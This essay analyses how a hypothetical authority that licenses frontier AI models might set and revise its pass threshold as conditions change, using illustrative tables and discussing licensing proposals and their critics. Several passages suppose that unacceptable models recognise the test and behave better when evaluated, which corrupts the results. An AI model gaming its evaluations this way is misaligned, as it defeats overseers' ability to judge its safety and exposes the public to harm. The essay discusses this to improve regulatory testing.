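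A developer can also refuse its own model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. A developer receives most of the profit from a release but suffers only part of any harm, so it will usually want a lower pass threshold than an outside authority would choose. If the developer still decides against a release, the authority would probably have refused the model on the same evidence. A developer's decision to release is much less informative, because it might approve many models that an authority should refuse.

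## How should a threshold for frontier AI move as models change?

An authority that licenses frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, should raise its pass threshold if more models become unacceptable or if licensing one by mistake becomes more harmful. It should lower the threshold if safeguards improve or delay becomes more harmful. If the test is weak, a moderate change in these conditions can lead the authority to refuse most acceptable models. A better test avoids most of those refusals at almost the same threshold.

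The authority in this example is hypothetical. Congress has not created one, and Tam notes in *United States* that bills that would require evaluations before release have not become law. Every input below is illustrative, including the base rate, for which nobody has a well-supported figure.

### What raises the threshold and what lowers it

Suppose models are on the same scale as the lorry drivers, so that unacceptable ones average 0, acceptable ones average 2 and the noise is 1. At first, 2% of models are unacceptable and a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal (L = 100). The formula for a known base rate then gives a threshold of 1.36, at which the authority refuses 26% of acceptable models and licenses 9% of unacceptable ones. Each row of the table changes one condition and keeps the others as they were:

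| Change | Threshold | Acceptable models refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 26% |
| More capable models raise the base rate to 10% | 2.20 | 58% |
| Each failure does five times as much harm (L = 500) | 2.16 | 56% |
| Unacceptable models recognise the test and average 1 instead of 0 | 2.21 | 58% |
| Better safety training halves the base rate to 1% | 1.01 | 16% |
| Safeguards after release prevent half the harm (L = 50) | 1.01 | 16% |
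| Delay does twice as much harm (L = 50) | 1.01 | 16% |

Greater capability can raise both L and the base rate. A model that can carry out a cyberattack does more damage when its safeguards fail than one that can only describe an attack. If safeguards don't keep up with capability, a larger share of models will be unacceptable. Greater capability can also make delay more harmful, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could help defenders fix them before attackers find them.

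If models recognise the test, the authority may not notice that its threshold is wrong. Kaur points out that an attack's success rate against a model known to be dangerous then overstates how much the authority can learn from a failed attack on the new model. Adding different tests may not help much, because if the model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the results depend on that strategy and together provide less evidence than they seem to.

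According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require to cover uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards.

### When several changes come together

Suppose the base rate rises to 10% and L rises to 500. The table compares the first period with this second one, using the same test and then a better one with a separation of 4. Harm per 100 models is measured in false refusals.

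| | First period | Second period, same test | Second period, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.36 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Acceptable models refused | 26% | 84% | 16% |
| Unacceptable models licensed | 8.7% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Total harm | 43 | 82 | 21 |
| Harm from refusing every model | 98 | 90 | 90 |

With the original test, the best threshold for the second period would refuse 84% of acceptable models. The test is hardly worth running at that threshold, since it saves only 8 units of harm compared with refusing every model. But keeping the old threshold of 1.36 would result in a total harm of about 461 units in the second period, five times the harm from refusing every model.

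On the better test, unacceptable models still average 0, but acceptable ones average 4. A threshold of 3 used to be above the average score of acceptable models and is now well below it. With that threshold, the authority can be just as strict with unacceptable models while refusing only 16% of acceptable ones.

Stronger safeguards, such as monitoring, could also reduce the refusals. But they would have to prevent about 96% of the harm from each false approval to bring the threshold back to 1.36 with the original test.

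### Why invest in tests

A better test becomes more valuable as conditions get worse. Raising the separation from 2 to 4 reduces total harm by the equivalent of about 37 false refusals per 100 models in the first period and 61 in the second. An authority that expects more dangerous models should therefore start improving its tests early, particularly since a new test may take years to develop and check.

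Running the old test more often may achieve little, because repeats don't remove bias. Kaur's comparison of fixed prompts with red-team campaigns shows why the type of test matters. In the first period, a result must be about twice as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one to justify a licence. In the second, it must be 56 times as likely. The table gives the number of independent trials without harmful output that would be enough:

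| Test | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts that produce harm from unacceptable models 1 time in 100 and acceptable ones 1 time in 200 | 142 | 798 |
| Campaign that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones | 2 | 10 |
| Campaign that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones | 1 | 2 |

The change in conditions adds 656 prompts to the first test but only one campaign to the last. Each campaign of the last kind has a 10% chance of succeeding against an acceptable model, so a rule that requires two such campaigns to fail would still refuse 19% of acceptable models. With ten of the weaker campaigns, almost no acceptable model would pass.

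### More models, more mistakes

If the threshold and base rate stay the same, the expected number of false approvals grows in proportion to the number of applicants. With the first-period figures, the authority would expect one false approval about every 29 years at 20 models a year, and about every six years at 100 models a year.

Suppose the authority had promised to make false approvals no more than once in 29 years. With 100 applicants a year, it could license only 1.7% of unacceptable models instead of 8.7%. This would require a threshold of 2.11, at which the authority would refuse 54% of acceptable models. By the base-rate rule, that threshold is right only if L is about 450.

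The promise is therefore stricter than the rule, which does not depend on the number of applicants. If the harms simply add up, the threshold that is best for one model is also best for a hundred similar ones. But having more models can be a reason to raise L. When the market has many good models, customers lose less if the authority refuses one, because they can use another. A second disaster might also do more harm than the first if emergency services had not yet recovered. An authority that sets an annual cap should check whether reasons like these justify it.

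Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed certain limits on computing power. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. About 30 publicly available models had passed that level by April 2025, and two had passed 10²⁶. The forecasts for the end of 2028 are:

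| Training computation | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

If an authority had to decide whether to license each of the 165 models with the first-period test, threshold and base rate, it would expect about 0.3 false approvals. With a base rate of 10% and the same threshold, it would expect 1.4. The forecast model counts extrapolate from trends between 2017 and 2023, and the underlying database covers only notable models, so the real numbers could be higher. Some of the models may never reach the European market, so the counts also don't translate directly into legal duties.

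A limit on computing power determines which models need a licence, not which ones pass. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such limits as compromises between what regulators ought to scrutinise and what they can measure. Regulators could keep the number of applicants stable by covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year. But a model could then escape review because its competitors had grown, even though it was just as dangerous as before. Smaller models can also catch up with older large ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, mentions that a language model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of two years earlier, which had 280 billion.

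### The case for licensing

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why frontier AI could suit a system in which developers need permission to release a model and, in some cases, to train one. Developers already work in stages that a regulator could turn into checkpoints. They know far more about their models than the government does, and needing approval would give them a reason to share that information. Dangerous capabilities require a huge investment that few models receive, so a regulator could examine each of those models closely. It could also control the terms of release and recall a licensed model that turned out to be dangerous, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024.

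The proposal is modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would first approve the developer's training plan and security measures. While the model was training, the regulator would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the model met them all, the regulator would issue a licence stating how the developer could release it and which safety measures had to continue.

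*Certified Safe* argues that licensing works especially well when society can tolerate very little risk. That is reasonable if the test is good, but with a large L and a poor test, the authority would mostly refuse acceptable models, as in the second period above. The proposal's first recommendation is therefore to improve evaluations, and it lists the difficulty of showing that a model meets each requirement among its main challenges. It also acknowledges that cheaper training could bring more applications than a regulator can handle.

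### Is an AI model too unlike a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most detailed argument for caution about licensing. Drug regulation depends on a well-defined product, known and measurable side effects, and an industry where new products and their trials are hard to hide. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

First, it is hard to say when a model becomes a new product. A developer or customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change could make it more dangerous. Requiring a new licence for every change would give the authority far more applications, but if no change required one, the licence would soon cover a system that nobody had tested. The authority could partly solve this by licensing a particular version with stated tools and safeguards, and requiring another test after a large enough change. In *Frontier AI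 Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that the conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The authority would need to consider all changes since the last test together, or a developer could avoid a new test by splitting one large change into several small ones.

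Second, nobody may be able to assign probabilities to the harms, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If the authority can estimate L but not the base rate, it can still set the threshold using minimax regret, which minimises the largest avoidable harm. With L = 100 and a separation of 2, the threshold is about 2.5, and the authority would refuse 68% of acceptable models. If it knew that the base rate was 2%, it would refuse 26%.

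No threshold protects against a harm that the test doesn't measure. An authority could demand an excellent score on biological questions and still license a model that caused a financial crash. The authority might reduce this danger by limiting the first release and watching for unexpected behaviour. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the most restrictive rule just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

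Third, the risks can spread. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anybody, but a thief could copy an unreleased model, or a developer in another country could build a similar one. Harm that spreads is larger, which raises L and therefore the threshold. But if the model spreads anyway, refusing a licence prevents less of the harm, which lowers the threshold. Suppose 30% of the harm from an unacceptable model would happen even after a refusal. The relevant L would then be 70 instead of 100, and the first-period threshold would fall from 1.36 to 1.18. Better security and international agreements would matter more than this adjustment, and security has to begin before the final test.

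Follow-up commitments are hard to enforce even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. An AI authority should therefore not lower its threshold because a developer has promised safeguards that are not yet in place.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing. American drug regulation began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. An AI authority could likewise begin with reporting rules and learn from them. But they acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before the authority had learned enough.

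### False security and the cost to newcomers

Lyons (2026) objects to mandatory licensing altogether in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a language model can behave unexpectedly in an almost unlimited range of situations. He doubts that a government could certify a model as safe if developers cannot eliminate their own models' false statements, and thinks a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

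A licence has to show that the expected harm from release is low enough, not that the model never makes mistakes. In the second-period example with the original test, only about 0.09% of licensed models would be unacceptable, compared with 10% of applicants. But that figure assumes that the authority knows the test's errors. If unacceptable models recognised the test and averaged 1 instead of 0, about 1.6% of licensed models would be unacceptable at the same threshold, or 17 times as many. The public could easily take a licence as a stronger guarantee than it was. Publishing the test's estimated errors would help, but the estimates would not include any undiscovered bias.

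Lyons also argues that established companies can afford the cost of approval more easily than start-ups, so licensing would reduce competition. A high threshold makes this worse. If the authority refuses 84% of acceptable models, a developer needs to submit more than six acceptable ones, on average, to get one licence. A large company might manage this, but a start-up could go bankrupt after its first refusal. With the better test, the average falls to about 1.2. Better testing therefore helps newcomers as well as public safety, especially if the government pays for it. (If it pays for everything, though, it also removes the cost that deters bad applications.)

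Lyons would rely instead on developers' own caution and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public without a government order, and gave selected companies access so they could improve their defences. That was responsible, but it doesn't show that every developer would do the same under commercial pressure. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

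### Can developers plan for a moving threshold?

A developer may spend a year and a lot of money on a model before applying for a licence. If the threshold rises from 1.36 to 3.01 during that year, an acceptable model's chance of passing falls from 74% to 16%. The developer might reasonably feel that the authority had changed the rules after the developer had invested.

Unpublished rules are worse than published ones. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the US government's power to block a model without meeting a stated threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. It warns that a president could use this power against a company for political reasons.

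But these objections apply more to secrecy and discretion than to moving the threshold. An authority can publish the formula, its estimates and the date of the next revision, while keeping the test questions secret. Developers could then predict roughly how the threshold would change. The authority could also tell a developer before training which threshold it expected to apply, and change it later only for stated reasons, such as capabilities well above the developer's forecast. This resembles the training approval in *Certified Safe*, which would require developers to estimate how a model's capabilities will progress.

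### Who sets the inputs?

Publishing the formula doesn't settle who chooses L and the base rate. James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that people tend to exaggerate the risks of AI and that the government should negotiate thresholds with industry. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, reporters have raised the opposite concern about Anthropic's draft bill. They consider its limits high and point out that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it.

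Disagreement about the inputs can greatly change the share of acceptable models that are refused. An optimist who puts the base rate at 1% and L at 20 would set the threshold at 0.2 and refuse about 4% of acceptable models. A pessimist who prefers the second-period figures, 10% and 500, would set it at 3 and refuse 84%. With a better test that has a separation of 4, they would refuse 1% and 16%. They would still disagree about the inputs, but the outcome would matter much less to developers.

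Smaller disagreements matter less. With a separation of 2, doubling L raises the threshold by only 0.35, and doubling a small base rate has almost the same effect. The authority therefore only needs estimates that are right to within a factor of about two.

It would also help to have different bodies set L and estimate the base rate. L is partly a judgement about how much disaster risk society should accept for the benefits of new models, so elected lawmakers have the best claim to set it. The base rate is a factual estimate that a technical body could make and defend in public. Developers should be able to submit evidence on both, but a negotiated base rate would reflect the parties' bargaining power more than the facts about the models.

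### Fixed, scheduled or individual thresholds

An authority could keep one threshold, revise it on a published schedule or calculate a new one for each applicant. To compare these rules, suppose that 100 models apply in each of the two periods above and that the test keeps its separation of 2. In the second period, half of the applicants are modest models with a base rate of 2% and half are highly capable models with a base rate of 18%, so the average is still 10%.

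| Rule | Harm in first period | Harm in second period | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.36 | 43 | 461 | 504 |
| Fixed at 2.66, the best single threshold for both periods | 74 | 87 | 160 |
| Revised on time | 43 | 82 | 125 |
| Revised after 25 models of the second period | 43 | 177 | 220 |
| Revised 25 models before the second period | 53 | 82 | 135 |
| Calculated for each applicant | 43 | 74 | 117 |
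| Refuse every model | 98 | 90 | 188 |

(Some totals differ by 1 because of rounding.)

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and hard to manipulate. It can do reasonably well if the authority correctly predicts both periods, as the second row assumes. But an authority that keeps its first threshold does far more harm than one that refuses every model.

A scheduled revision does better than any fixed threshold if it comes at the right time. Reacting 25 models too late raises total harm by 95, compared with only 10 for reacting 25 models too early. A schedule should therefore allow an emergency revision when good evidence shows that conditions have worsened, such as a serious incident or a sudden rise in models' ability to recognise tests. Decreases in the threshold can usually wait for the next scheduled date.

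Setting a threshold for each applicant does slightly better again, because the threshold is 2.16 for modest models and 3.35 for highly capable ones. The certification basis in *Certified Safe* would allow this, because it sets requirements for one model at a time. But individual thresholds reduce harm by only about 8 units, and that benefit would disappear if developers got eight of the 50 highly capable models classified as modest. They also give officials more room for favouritism. A practical compromise would be two or three published categories, based on capabilities that are hard for developers to hide, with a scheduled threshold for each.

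After raising the threshold, the authority also has to decide what to do about models it has already licensed. A higher base rate among new applicants is no reason to withdraw an old licence, because it isn't evidence about the older models. But if attackers have found a way to do more harm with the older models, L has risen for those models too. A model that only just earned its licence when L was 100 would need stronger evidence at 500, so the authority should retest the borderline models first.
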